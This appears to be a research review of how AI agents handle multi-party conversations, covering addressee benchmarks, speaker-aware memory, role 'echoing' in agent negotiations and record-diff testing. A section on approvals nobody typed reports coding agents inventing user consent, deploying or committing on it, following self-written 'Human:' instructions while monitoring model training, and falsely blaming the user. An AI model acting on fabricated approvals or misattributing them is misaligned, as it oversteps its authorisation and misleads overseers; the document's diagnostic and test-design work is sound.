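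Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, also used the AMI Meeting Corpus, a collection of recordings in which four people act as a design team. The possible answers were one of the four participants, the group, or nobody. Fukuda and colleagues tested the models on 4,051 utterances from ten meetings and compared them with people on 347 of those.

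| | All 4,051 utterances | The 347 that people also judged |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "the group" | 47.6% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 47.3% | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.3% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| A simple classifier trained on these meetings | 56.4% | – |
| People | – | 66.6% |

Gemini's scores on the two sets were similar, but its margins over the fixed answer were not. Speakers addressed one person in about half of the smaller set and in less than a third of the full set, so Gemini beat the fixed answer by 33 points on the smaller set and by only 8 on the full one. A developer who quoted only the 33-point margin would make the model look better than it did on the full set.

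The simple classifier did slightly better than Gemini on the full set, using only the current and previous speakers, the sentence length, and whether the sentence contained "you" or a conjunction. It was trained on other meetings in the same collection, so it could learn how the annotators tended to label them, while the language models could not.

In the Japanese discussions, Qwen3-32B often named one person when the answer key gave "the group", the opposite of GPT-4o's mistake. Some of these errors may come from the answer key, because Fukuda and colleagues labelled an utterance "the group" when it contained remarks to different people. A model that named one of those people was marked wrong.

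The human score is a more realistic target than 100%. Twelve people watched the meetings on video, which paused after each utterance so they could answer by intuition. They used English at work but were not native speakers, who might have done better.

Both models relied heavily on what people had said earlier. Without the preceding conversation, Gemini dropped from 61.4% to 38.3% on the smaller set, and Qwen3-14B dropped from 52.3% to 42.5% on the full one, below the fixed-answer baseline. Qwen3-14B kept improving with more context, up to about 40 utterances. Removing the sound and video while keeping the transcript lowered Gemini's score by less than two points. A harness that shows an agent only the newest message therefore removes most of the information the agent needs to tell whether it is being addressed.

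Gemini's score rose to 64.1% when Fukuda and colleagues added written labels for where the speaker was looking, even though it already had the video. A chat may have reply links and @-mentions instead of gaze. If the model received these as labels, it would not have to guess who is being addressed.

### Whether address comes in degrees

All these tests assume that every utterance has one correct label. Mori, Inoue and colleagues argued in *On the Structure of Address in Multi-Party Dialogue* (July 2026) that this assumption is often too simple, and that a speaker can address one listener strongly and another weakly.

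The later study used the same collection of Japanese discussions as the earlier test of GPT-4o. Three annotators independently labelled each of 3,078 turns as addressed to a particular person, to everyone, to anyone who cared to answer, or to no one, with two further labels for rare or unclear cases. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. About 55% of the labels named a particular person, compared with 19% in the earlier test, which covered 387 turns. Some of that difference may come from the choice of turns, but the instructions to annotators can also change how often each label is used, and therefore the score a model would get by always giving the same answer.

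One of their examples comes from a discussion about a trip to Tokyo. C looks at B and asks what they were supposed to do there. B looks at A and asks whether they had planned anything at all. A looks at C and answers, "Shopping." Two annotators decided A was addressing C, and the third decided A was addressing everyone. Mori and colleagues think both readings are partly right, because A's answer is mainly for C but also responds to B's doubt.

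To put numbers on this, they gave each turn a point θ = (θ₁, θ₂), whose two coordinates run from 0 to 1 and stand for how strongly the speaker is addressing each of the two listeners. Each label *c* has an ideal point *v*:

| Label | Ideal point |
|---|---|
| First listener | (1, 0) |
| Second listener | (0, 1) |
| Everyone | (1, 1) |
| No one | (0, 0) |

The probability that annotator *j* chooses label *c* is then

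Pr(*c*) ∝ exp(α*ⱼ*₍*c*₎ − λ₍*c*₎ ‖θ − *v*₍*c*₎‖²)

Here α is the annotator's general tendency to choose that label, and λ controls how quickly the label becomes less likely as the turn moves away from its ideal point. The two levels don't have to add up to 1, since a speaker can fully address both listeners at once. For "Shopping", two votes for C and one for everyone put C's level near the top of the scale and B's at an intermediate point, whereas a majority vote would have recorded B as not addressed.

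Mori and colleagues then tested whether the graded levels or yes/no labels from majority votes better predicted what the listeners did. In the graded model, a typical listener's chance of speaking next rose from about 32% at level 0 to 58% at level 1. The researchers measured, on a logarithmic scale, how well each approach predicted observations left out of the fitting. The graded levels scored higher by 14.4 for who spoke next (standard error 4.9), by 39.2 for how long listeners looked at the speaker (7.9), and by 3.5 for small responses such as "uh-huh" (1.6).

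These results fit the idea of partial address, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that address is all or nothing but sometimes hard to read. Annotators would then split on the unclear turns, and listeners, who were just as unsure, would look at the speaker less and reply less often. Graded levels would still predict better than a majority vote because they distinguish a 3–0 result from a 2–1 result. Asking annotators to rate separately how strongly the speaker addressed a listener and how confident they were in that judgment would help to tell the explanations apart.

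A developer can improve a test without settling this. If the answer key records the number of votes for each label, the developer can report unanimous items separately from split ones. The usual majority vote also discards turns on which no label wins. The Japanese data had 134 such turns, and an agent might do best to ask for clarification on turns like these.

### Telling the model how people are related

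People often use who is in the room to work out whom a remark is for. If a child is present, "Have you done your homework?" is probably meant for the child. Jin, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn*, tested whether models benefit from a list of the relationships between the people present.

The test used 8,978 utterances from Chinese TV dramas and 2,587 from English-language series. For each utterance, the model received the list of characters and the dialogue up to that point, and had to name everyone the speaker was addressing. Depending on the condition, it received no other information, the characters' relative rank (superior, peer or inferior), or their exact relationship, such as parent, boss or friend. An answer counted as correct only if it named all of the addressees and nobody else. The table gives the gain from adding exact relationships.

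| Model | Chinese dramas | English-language series |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +6.3 points | +0.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.8 | +3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.7 | +8.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.4 | +3.1 |

GPT-5 mini improved from 73.2% to 79.5% on the Chinese scripts. Rank alone helped about as much as the exact relationship, so a company may get most of the benefit by adding a few lines from its organisation chart to the prompt. It is hard to predict how much a model will improve, because the one that gained most in one language gained least in the other.

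Utterances that mention somebody other than the addressee were the hardest type for every model on the Chinese scripts, and the hardest type in the English ones too. In one example, a speaker who is talking to someone else wonders what Xiaobao did today. Priya's request to Omar to "tell the user I approved it" is of this kind, because it mentions Lena but isn't addressed to her. Relationship information raised accuracy on these utterances by 4 to 7 points for three of the four models on the Chinese scripts. But these utterances made up only about 4% of those scripts, so a model that got them all wrong would lose only about four points overall. An agent that wrote to whoever a message mentioned could therefore still get a good average score.

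Names gave the model a lot of information too. When Jin and colleagues replaced them with labels such as P1 and P2, Qwen3-32B's accuracy without relationship information fell from 73.1% to 59.4% on the Chinese scripts and from 62.8% to 52.8% on the English ones. Adding the relationships brought it back only to 62.1% and 57.9%. Some characters in the Chinese scripts have names that reveal the relationship, like "Liu's mom", and a model may also have learned about well-known series in training. A harness that identifies people by account number could cause a similar drop in accuracy, so the test should use the same identifiers as the real chat.

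Rewording the question changed the scores more than any of the gains in the table. Jin and colleagues tried five rewordings of their prompt on Llama 3.1 8B and measured F1, which gives partial credit for naming some of the addressees. Without relationship information, the scores on the English scripts ranged from 52.7 to 75.4. Relationship information helped with most wordings, but two developers who each tried one prompt could reach very different conclusions about the same model.

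Jin and colleagues also trained two of the models on the task. Llama's accuracy on the Chinese scripts rose from 61.4% to 80.9% when it wasn't given relationship information. The same characters appeared in the training and test scripts, so the model may partly have learned who usually talks to whom. A company that trains a model on its own chat logs should reserve some conversations for testing, including some between people who don't appear in the training data.

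The correct answer in these tests always named somebody. The prompt offered no way to answer "nobody", and Jin and colleagues removed lines addressed to everyone from the English set. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model will stay out of a conversation when it should.

A separate test came closer to that problem. The model played each character except the current speaker and had to judge whether that character might speak next. On the English scripts, gpt-oss-120b answered yes for 99.7% of the characters who did speak next and 99.5% of those who didn't, so its answers barely distinguished the two groups. GPT-5 mini improved on the Chinese scripts when it was given the characters' relationships. It answered yes more often for the actual next speaker (84.6%, up from 80.6%) and less often for the others (66.4%, down from 70.4%). The second rate shouldn't be zero, because several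 people could plausibly speak at many points in a conversation, but an agent that spoke whenever it answered yes would still speak too often.

### Building a paired test

A paired test changes one fact that should change the answer and keeps everything else the same. This makes it easier to see why a model failed than in a test made from ordinary conversations, where the topic, names and wording all change from one item to the next.

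Suppose Priya and Omar share the chat with the agent and their colleagues Sam and Noor. In each version below, the model sees the sender, the addressee and the message. It must say who should send the draft and who should receive it, according to the message.

| What changes | Sender | Addressee | Message | Who sends it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original) | Priya | Omar | Lena told Noor I should send you the draft | Priya | Omar |
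| The speaker | Sam | Omar | Lena told Noor I should send you the draft | Sam | Omar |
| The addressee | Priya | The agent | Lena told Noor I should send you the draft | Priya | The agent |
| The quotation marks | Priya | Omar | Lena told Noor "I should send you the draft" | Lena | Noor |

Changing the speaker changes only the first answer, changing the addressee changes only the second, and adding quotation marks changes both. If a model gives "Priya" as the sender in the second row, the developer knows it has missed the change of speaker. Because there is no "that" after "Noor", the developer can add the quotation marks without changing any words, which avoids the flaw in the item about Adam's grades.

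The developer should count a pair as passed only if the model gets both the original and the changed version right. A model that ignored quotation marks would get three of the four rows right but fail every quotation pair.

The set also needs pairs in which the answer should stay the same. For example, the developer could add a sentence about how often Noor needs drafts, or one about how often Omar does. Neither sentence affects the rules for "I" and "you", so a model that changes its answer is using details of the story to interpret the pronoun, as the older models did with "you".

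In a real chat, people often don't mark whom they're addressing, and a second group of pairs can cover that. Priya's message is always "Yes, you can send Lena the draft". In one version, Omar has just asked whether there is anything left to do, so he is the addressee. In the other, the agent has asked, so the message is addressed to the agent. The message also mentions Lena, who isn't the addressee in either version, so these pairs include the type of utterance that was hardest for the models in the TV scripts. Some further items should have no particular addressee, and the developer should report the results for those separately.

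A few precautions keep a model from passing or failing for the wrong reason:

- Give each name each part equally often, and change the order of the answer options, so that a preference for "Priya" or for the first option gains nothing.
- Ask every question in several wordings and report the range of scores.
- Have at least three people answer the items with an unmarked addressee, and keep their votes in the key.
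- Write new items for each language, since a word-for-word translation may need a different answer.
- Run the items through the real harness, with its own labels for senders and its own limit on earlier messages.

A test with more pairs can find rarer faults. If a model passes 100 independent pairs without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence. Swapping the names in one sentence a hundred times doesn't produce 100 independent pairs, because a model that can handle the sentence once will probably handle it every time. The developer needs many different sentences, preferably adapted from real messages sent by people at the company.

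## Testing whether an agent keeps track of who said what

In the tests of "I" and "you", the model read a short passage that contained everything it needed. An agent that has worked with Priya and Omar for months has to keep track of thousands of messages and assign each statement to the participant who made it, a task called speaker attribution. It may wrongly credit Omar's promise to Priya. It may also write "yes, go ahead" itself and then act as if Priya had written it. If it negotiates with a supplier's agent on Priya's behalf, it may begin to talk as if it were the supplier. Researchers have measured how well agents keep group members apart and how often they take on their conversation partner's role. The evidence that agents mistake their own words for the user's is so far limited to a handful of user reports.

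### Questions whose answer depends on who is asking

A long group chat doesn't fit into a model's input, so many agents rely on a memory system. This is a program that stores past messages, or notes about them, and fetches a few when somebody asks a question. Developers built most of these systems for one person talking to one assistant, where nobody needs to record who "I" is. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *GroupMemBench*, tested eight of them on group conversations. (They are not the team that built Muses-Bench.)

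The dataset contains 120,000 generated workplace messages, divided equally among four industries. A program first created a map of projects, topics, stages of work and employees, and gave each employee a role, a tone and a writing style. For each new message, it followed a path through the map to set the author, the thread and, for a reply, the message it answers. GPT-5 then wrote the text. About a quarter of the replies express disagreement, about one message in twenty contains a small mistake, and some groups reverse a decision they had made. Because the program set the author before GPT-5 wrote each message, the record of who said what doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the chat.

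Each question belongs to a particular employee, so the agent's answer has three inputs:

answer = *f*(*q*, *u*, *M*)

Here *q* is the question, *u* is the person asking and *M* is the memory. In a chat with one person, *u* never changes, and most designs leave it out. In a group, the answer to "What did I promise Lena?" depends on whether Priya or Omar is asking.

The questions are of six kinds:

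- First-person questions require the agent to connect "I" with the right employee.
- Ambiguous-term questions use the asker's vocabulary, while the answer sits in a message from someone in a different role. "Token" may be a piece of text to one engineer and a login credential to another.
- Changed-decision questions concern something the group decided and later revised.
- Linked-message questions need evidence from several distant messages.
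- Date questions depend on when something happened or was due.
- Unanswerable questions concern something nobody mentioned, so the agent should say that it doesn't know.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. BM25 and embedding search both search the original messages. BM25, an old search formula, ranks them by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. Embedding search ranks them by how similar their meaning is to the question's. GraphRAG builds a network of the people and things in the messages and summarises it. The other five are memory systems made for agents.

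| System | First person | Ambiguous terms | Changed decisions | Linked messages | Dates | Unanswerable | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 40.8 | 37.7 | 17.8 | 42.3 | 54.9 | 77.1 | 46.0 |
| BM25 | 40.8 | 14.2 | 25.2 | 40.1 | 54.9 | 78.0 | 43.2 |
| HippoRAG | 42.9 | 30.2 | 27.1 | 39.6 | 29.6 | 75.2 | 39.7 |
| Embedding search | 46.9 | 21.7 | 23.4 | 36.3 | 32.7 | 75.2 | 38.0 |
| A-Mem | 46.9 | 26.4 | 22.4 | 35.2 | 23.5 | 67.9 | 35.1 |
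| MemGPT | 28.6 | 20.8 | 17.8 | 22.5 | 12.4 | 78.0 | 28.2 |
| Mem0 | 20.4 | 11.3 | 4.7 | 22.0 | 16.7 | 82.6 | 25.7 |
| GraphRAG | 14.3 | 19.8 | 14.0 | 12.1 | 5.6 | 67.0 | 20.6 |

Yang and colleagues had an agent with standard retrieval try each question, made the question harder if the agent succeeded, and kept only questions that it failed, so these scores don't estimate how often an agent would fail in ordinary use. Comparing the systems' scores is more useful, although the filter may have disadvantaged systems similar to that agent.

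BM25 beat four of the five agent memory systems, and it needs no language model to prepare the messages. Only Hindsight did better, and preparing the messages for it cost about $32 per industry. On first-person questions, no memory system did better than embedding search. There were only 49 of these questions, though, so the gap between 46.9% and 40.8% is three questions.

Yang and colleagues trace one first-person question through all eight systems. A compliance officer asks, "Who do I need aligned on formatting rules" for a plan. The answer, Finance and Data Engineering, is in a message he wrote himself. BM25 ranked that message second, and the agent answered correctly. Embedding search ranked it seventh, below several messages from other people, but the agent read all ten results and found it. Hindsight had rewritten the message as a note that still included his name, and the agent answered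 correctly from that too.

The other five systems failed. Mem0 had shortened several messages to notes that gave only the topic, and the agent guessed "Legal, Risk, and Reporting teams." A-Mem returned three posts by a data analyst who had written more about the subject, and the agent gave no answer. HippoRAG returned similar requests from other employees, one of them also a compliance officer, and the agent merged their lists, which added the quality-assurance team and the owners of the report templates. An agent that mixes up people's requests could tell Priya that she needs an approval only Omar needs.

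In most of the wrong answers, the system had failed to fetch the message containing the answer. This happened on 41% to 79% of questions, depending on the system. On another 7% to 24%, the agent had the right message but still answered wrongly. Questions involving ambiguous terms were the exception, and better search alone won't fix them, because the agent usually got fewer than 40% of them right even when it had the right message.

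An agent may answer a first-person question wrongly because it mixed up two people or because it found nothing. A developer can tell which happened with a paired test like the ones for "I" and "you". Priya and Omar promise Lena different things in the same chat, and then each asks there, "What did I promise Lena?" If Priya gets Omar's answer, the agent confused them, and if both get "I don't know", the search failed.

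### Recording the speaker and the person a statement is about

If Omar tells an agent that Priya agreed to Monday, the note "Priya agreed to Monday" leaves out an important detail, which is that the information came from Omar. In *SpeakerMem-R1*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a memory system that keeps the two people separate. Every note has a source, the person who supplied the information (here Omar), and an owner, the person it concerns (here Priya).

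The system stores each message word for word, with its speaker, time and channel, and a language model adds notes. Some notes belong to the group instead of a person. If Omar writes "then it is settled", the model should file this as a group decision, even though one person typed it. When somebody changes their mind, the system links a new note to the old one and keeps both. To answer a question, it searches the original messages and looks up notes separately for each person the question concerns, so that notes on talkative members don't crowd out those on quiet ones.

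Zheng and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write the notes. Part of its reward was

0.8 × average(*Fₚ*) + 0.2 × minimum(*Fₚ*)

where *Fₚ* measures how closely the notes about person *p* match a reference set. The average alone would let good notes about Priya make up for bad notes about a colleague who rarely writes. The minimum makes the worst-recorded person count. On 305 questions about groups outside the training data, the full reward scheme raised accuracy from 57.4% to 68.2%, compared with 71.5% when a much larger model wrote the notes.

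On GroupMemBench, the result depended on which language model ran the system. The table compares it with BM25.

| Questions | BM25 → SpeakerMem-R1, with DeepSeek V4 Flash | BM25 → SpeakerMem-R1, with GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 46.9 → 51.0 | 49.0 → 49.0 |
| Ambiguous terms | 15.1 → 31.1 | 18.9 → 38.7 |
| Changed decisions | 23.4 → 33.6 | 27.1 → 26.2 |
| Linked messages | 41.8 → 43.4 | 43.4 → 42.3 |
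| Dates | 41.4 → 50.6 | 56.8 → 42.0 |
| Unanswerable | 89.9 → 73.4 | 71.9 → 57.6 |
| All | 44.6 → 47.9 | 46.2 → 42.7 |

SpeakerMem-R1's 3.3-point gain with DeepSeek became a 3.5-point loss with GPT-5.6-luna. Scores improved clearly with both models only on questions about ambiguous terms, where they roughly doubled. Both models did worse on unanswerable questions, perhaps because extra notes give the agent more material to build a false answer from. Without the unanswerable questions, SpeakerMem-R1 leads 42.1% to 34.2% with DeepSeek and trails 39.3% to 40.3% with GPT-5.6-luna.

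In the same experiments, Zheng and colleagues ran Mem0, A-Mem and HippoRAG with GPT-5.6-luna at every stage. The three systems scored between 20% and 27%, still far below BM25. So Yang and colleagues' use of GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, to prepare the memories does not fully explain why the memory systems lost to BM25 in the GroupMemBench results.

SocialMemBench, a benchmark of social group chats, tests this more directly with a category of questions on speaker attribution. With DeepSeek, SpeakerMem-R1 got 80.0% of those questions right, or 90.0% when Zheng and colleagues turned off an optional second search. BM25 got 66.2% and Mem0 11.3%. The chats are short enough to fit whole in the model's input, and DeepSeek got 73.8% when Zheng and colleagues gave it the entire conversation. About a quarter of its answers were wrong even though no message was missing, so memory failures don't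 explain every attribution error. Questions about each member's position on an issue were much harder. SpeakerMem-R1 answered 4.5% of them fully correctly, and DeepSeek with the whole conversation answered 18.2%.

When Zheng and colleagues removed the original messages from their system, its GroupMemBench score fell by 14.8 points. When they removed the notes instead, it fell by 5.9. This may be the most useful result for a developer with a limited budget. Keeping every message intact, with its sender and time, is therefore the first thing to get right, and it takes relatively few tokens. BM25 used about 1 million tokens on this benchmark, compared with about 20 million for SpeakerMem-R1. Neither the notes nor the messages help if the harness has dropped the senders' names, because the system assumes a correct list of participants and a correct sender for each message.

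### Approvals that nobody typed

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and publish websites from a user's computer. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes two cases from January 2026. Dwyer, a programmer, had been running the agent for months with its permission prompts turned off.

In one case, a user asked an agent to open a preview of an article he was writing and list the five worst typos. The agent found five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." and published the draft with the typos in it. When the user asked whether it had really done that, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" It fixed the errors and published the article again.

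In the other case, the agent had been looking for cheap flights and had missed some routes. It asked whether to run the search again, then answered its own question with "That's enough, thanks!" In the same invented reply, it praised the Amsterdam–Johannesburg prices and promised that Dwyer would check the remaining routes by hand. The only loss was that the search went unfinished.

A follow-up article, *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026), describes similar reports from other users. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to an expensive AI chip, and then attributed the instruction to the user. In another, the agent asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as approval to save the changes.

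In the LessWrong post *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, two people describe leaving the agent in a loop to monitor the training of AI models. Between checks, it sometimes wrote itself a message that began with "Human:". Some of these messages contained instructions to change how it monitored the training, and it followed them. They saw this with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, two versions of the underlying model.

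A commenter on the post described a case from late March. The agent asked whether to save some work and update a settings file, and then received a notice that a background task had finished. The next text was "Yes, please commit", followed by a detailed instruction about the settings. The agent had begun reading a file when the user interrupted to say he hadn't typed that. The agent agreed that the message wasn't the user's and dropped it. Dwyer's agent had blamed Dwyer for the invented message, so an agent's account of who wrote something is poor evidence either way.

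These are all user reports, which show that the error happens but not how often, because nobody counted the sessions in which it didn't happen. People are also more likely to notice and post about an invented approval when the agent acts on it and causes damage. Dwyer saw the problem several times in one day and then not again for months. Anthropic has since released newer models, and the reports can't show whether the problem has become rarer.

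### Did the harness mislabel the text, or did the model write it?

Dwyer first suspected that the harness was putting the "user" label on text written by a subagent or by the model in its private reasoning. The model would then read that text on the next step as the user's. Given that input, it would be right to treat the text as an instruction and to insist that the user had said it.

The rival explanation is that the model writes the user's next message within its own turn and carries on from there. Language models learn from text that includes both sides of conversations, so they can easily keep writing when it is the other person's turn to speak. Normally, a special marker ends the model's turn and the harness waits for the user. If the model writes "Human:" as plain text instead, its turn continues. The label may be correct in this case, but the model still goes wrong by acting on its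 own words as if they were the user's.

Mislabelling alone can't explain Dwyer's cases. No harness contains a stock sentence about flights to Johannesburg, so either the main model or a subagent must have written it. It's unclear whether the harness then mislabelled the text. Dwyer later doubted his first explanation, after readers described similar behaviour in other interfaces and with other models. Several also said it tends to happen when a conversation is close to the model's length limit. That is consistent with a model error, but also with a harness error, because harnesses cut and rearrange more text at that point.

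The best-documented case involves both causes. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a thread on the support forum for the code editor Cursor, a user reports that the agent offered some options and then acted on a message the user never sent, which chose option B. The agent ran Opus 4.7 in Cursor's own harness. Cursor's staff confirmed two faults. Their program sometimes sent the model a notice that its last reply had been interrupted and that it should continue, even when the reply was complete. The model also copied structural labels such as "Human:" from its input into its output, where they could look like a real message from the user. Together, these faults produced a loop of requests that used up some of the user's paid allowance. Staff later said that the false interruption notices had become much less common, but that they were still tracking the fake messages.

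Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained the cases in Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which it published in April 2026, covers three other faults: a lower default level of reasoning, a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. The earliest of these dates from 4 March, so none can have caused what Dwyer saw in January. In late March, the deleted reasoning could have made the agent forget why it had done something, but it wouldn't by itself have added an approval to the conversation.

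An investigator who finds "Please deploy" labelled "user" in a saved conversation file can't tell from the label who wrote it. In the 88 Claude Code conversations analysed in *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026), 86.7% of the 17,305 entries labelled "user" were probably not typed by a person. Most of the entries were tool output or text that Claude Code had inserted.

Three records would settle most cases: what the user entered, the model's output before the harness changed it, and the exact input the harness sent to the model next.

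| What happened | In the record of the user's input? | In the model's raw output? | Label in the next input |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user wrote it and forgot | Yes | No | User |
| The harness inserted it | No | No | User |
| The model wrote it and the harness mislabelled it | No | Yes | User |
| The model wrote it and took it for the user's | No | Yes | Assistant |

The investigator also needs the raw output of every subagent, since one of them may have written the words. If the model wrote "Please deploy" and called the deployment tool in the same uninterrupted output, it acted before the harness could relabel anything, so the last row applies whatever the label became afterwards. No published report includes all these records. Even a complete set would show only which label the text carried, not whether the model has some internal mark for its own messages.

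A developer can test for this error without waiting for an incident. One test ends a long session with a question from the agent, leaves the question unanswered, and lets a background task finish, as in the case from late March. The developer then counts how often the agent invents the user's reply. If the agent does this once in 1,000 sessions, the developer needs about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which may be why ordinary testing misses it.

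Another test measures how often the agent obeys a reply the user never sent. The developer places "Yes, please deploy" after the agent's question in three versions of the same conversation: as a real user message, as part of the agent's own previous output, and inside the result of a tool call. The agent should deploy only in the first version. This test takes far fewer runs because the developer inserts the false reply instead of waiting for the rare run in which one appears.

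### Slipping into a conversation partner's part

Companies have begun to let agents negotiate with each other. Priya's agent might book a hotel room through the hotel's agent, with no person reading along. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) found that an agent in this position sometimes starts to speak for the other side.

Shekkizhar and colleagues define echoing as abandoning an assigned identity and taking on characteristics of the conversation partner. In one of their examples, a hotel's agent offers a customer's agent a room with late checkout for $160. The customer's agent replies that it has saved the offer, tells the hotel what "you'll be getting", and asks, "Is there anything else I can assist you with today". In another, an agent meant to buy batteries writes a formal offer to sell 100,000 of them for $320,000.

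In one study, researchers paired 22 versions of customer agents with three seller agents, making 66 configurations, and ran more than 2,500 conversations. Most involved booking hotels, selling cars or buying industrial supplies. Each agent had private goals and tools, and the agents in a conversation shared only their messages. GPT-4o read each completed conversation and judged whether an agent had slipped out of its role, and where.

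Depending on the model, between 5% and 70% of conversations contained echoing. The subject of the conversation mattered too.

| Model | Echoing in the three sales settings |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% |
| GPT-4o | 17% (supplies), 25% (hotels), 58% (cars) |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, averaged 11.5%, so model size alone doesn't explain the error. Models with reasoning turned on echoed only slightly less often (in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% without it), and the rate was almost identical at low, medium and high effort. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so a developer using a current one would need to measure its rate again.

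The figures also depend on which model judges the conversations. On a sample of the same conversations, GPT-4o found echoing in 28.0% and GPT-4.1 in 46.2%. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's verdict 91.1% of the time, which supports the broad pattern. But if a developer switches judges between two versions of an agent, the score could change a lot even when the agent's behaviour hasn't.

On average, echoing began at turn 7.6. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the model's attention to its instructions may fade as the conversation grows. Echoing may instead depend on the stage of the deal. By the seventh or eighth turn, the agents are often confirming the terms, which is when a buyer and a seller say the most similar things. The echoing in the hotel example happens at exactly that point. To test which explanation is right, a developer could add several turns of questions about the hotel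 before the negotiation begins. If echoing still starts around turn eight, the likely cause is the length of the conversation, but if it starts later, when the agents confirm the terms, the likely cause is the stage of the deal.

It is also unclear whether the agents are copying their partners. If copying were the whole explanation, seller agents should start talking like customers about as often as customer agents start talking like sellers, but customer agents echoed more often. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training may favour the company's side of a conversation, so a customer's agent that offers to assist the hotel may be falling back on the usual manner of an AI assistant. A test with two customer agents, such as two travellers arranging to share a room, would help because neither could copy a seller's language from the other.

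Telling the agent more firmly who it is helped some models, but not reliably. The strongest prompt said that the agent represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed above 60% with every prompt. Repeating the agent's identity every few turns made the conversations disorderly.

Changing the message format worked better. Shekkizhar and colleagues required the agent to fill in two fields each time it spoke, first a short description of its own role and then the message. The harness passed only the message to the other agent. Echoing fell to 9%. They tested this only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini models had trouble combining the format with tools. The 9% therefore can't be compared directly with the 32.8%, which includes the Gemini models' high rates.

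The same idea is easy to try with an agent like Priya's. The agent would write "I am buying for Priya" before each message, and the harness would remove that line before sending the rest. The developer should still read a sample of the messages, since an agent could state the right role and then write the other side's reply.

Completing a task is weak evidence that an agent kept to its role. About 93% of the conversations ended in a deal, and Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in those. A test that checked only for a completed deal would have passed every case of echoing they found. Testers need to check the terms of the deal separately from the wording, because an agent that slips out of its role doesn't always get a worse deal for its own side. In one car sale, the seller's agent asked for $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer's agent replied like a salesman,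 offering to include the camera and keep the total at $35,000, and the seller's agent accepted.

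## Testing whether an agent acts on the right person, file or record

An agent can track who said what and still act on the wrong person, file or record. Suppose Priya writes to it, "Lena's fault is fixed, so close her ticket." The company has two customers called Lena, each with an open ticket, and only one reported the fault. The agent might close the right ticket, the other Lena's, or both.

| Check | Closes the right ticket | Closes the wrong ticket | Closes both |
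|---|---|---|---|
| The agent called the tool that closes tickets | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The tool reported success | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The agent told Priya that it had closed Lena's ticket | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The right ticket is now closed | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Nothing else has changed | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The first three checks can't distinguish the outcomes. Limiting the agent's choice of tools doesn't help either, because an agent with only one tool can still use it on the wrong target, as *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) notes. A tester could compare the ticket number in the tool call with the correct one, but requiring calls to match exactly would also fail an agent that got the right result by another route. The last two checks are of the records themselves, and a test needs both.

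### Comparing every record before and after

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, describe a way to do this. They run agents on copies of four workplace services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Their program saves every database table before the agent starts (*T*ᵇᵉᶠᵒʳᵉ) and after it finishes (*T*ᵃᶠᵗᵉʳ), then works out three sets of changes:

- added: *T*ᵃᶠᵗᵉʳ ∖ *T*ᵇᵉᶠᵒʳᵉ, the rows that exist only afterwards
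- deleted: *T*ᵇᵉᶠᵒʳᵉ ∖ *T*ᵃᶠᵗᵉʳ, the rows that existed only at the start
- modified: the pairs (*x*, *x*′) that have the same identifier but different contents

Each task has a list of expected changes. The agent fails if it makes any other change, except in fields the tester has chosen to ignore, such as the time of the last update. In one task, the agent has to find two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis and delete the one in the wrong folder. An agent that deletes the correctly filed copy has used the right tool the right number of times, but comparing its changes with the list shows that it deleted the wrong row.

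The tester should take the final state from the database, not from the agent's transcript. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), an audit of tests like these, found a tool in MedAgentBench that returned "executed successfully" without writing anything. The graders for those tasks used the transcript, so they couldn't detect the missing write.

Comparing final states still misses some mistakes. If the agent closes the wrong ticket, notices and reopens it, the records may look untouched even though the customer has received a notice. A log of every change would show this. Telling one Lena about the other's account changes no record, so a person or a program has to read the messages too. An agent that picks a Lena at random will also be right half the time, so one correct result doesn't show that it can tell them apart.

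Repeating each task exposes some of that luck. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each and checked the final records. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, but it got all 20 attempts right on only 47.5% of the tasks. A wrong change to the records was the main problem in 2.0% of its failures, compared with 27.8% for the older o3-pro. However, that category includes both changes to the wrong record and wrong changes to the right one, and Li and colleagues had removed tasks with ambiguous goals.

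### A test needs a wrong record to hit

Comparing records can show that an agent acted on the wrong target only if the data contain a plausible wrong target. Tau-bench, a widely used customer-service test, has a tool that looks up a shop's customers by name and zip code and returns the first match. No two of its 500 customers share both a name and a zip code, so an agent could never open a namesake's account this way.

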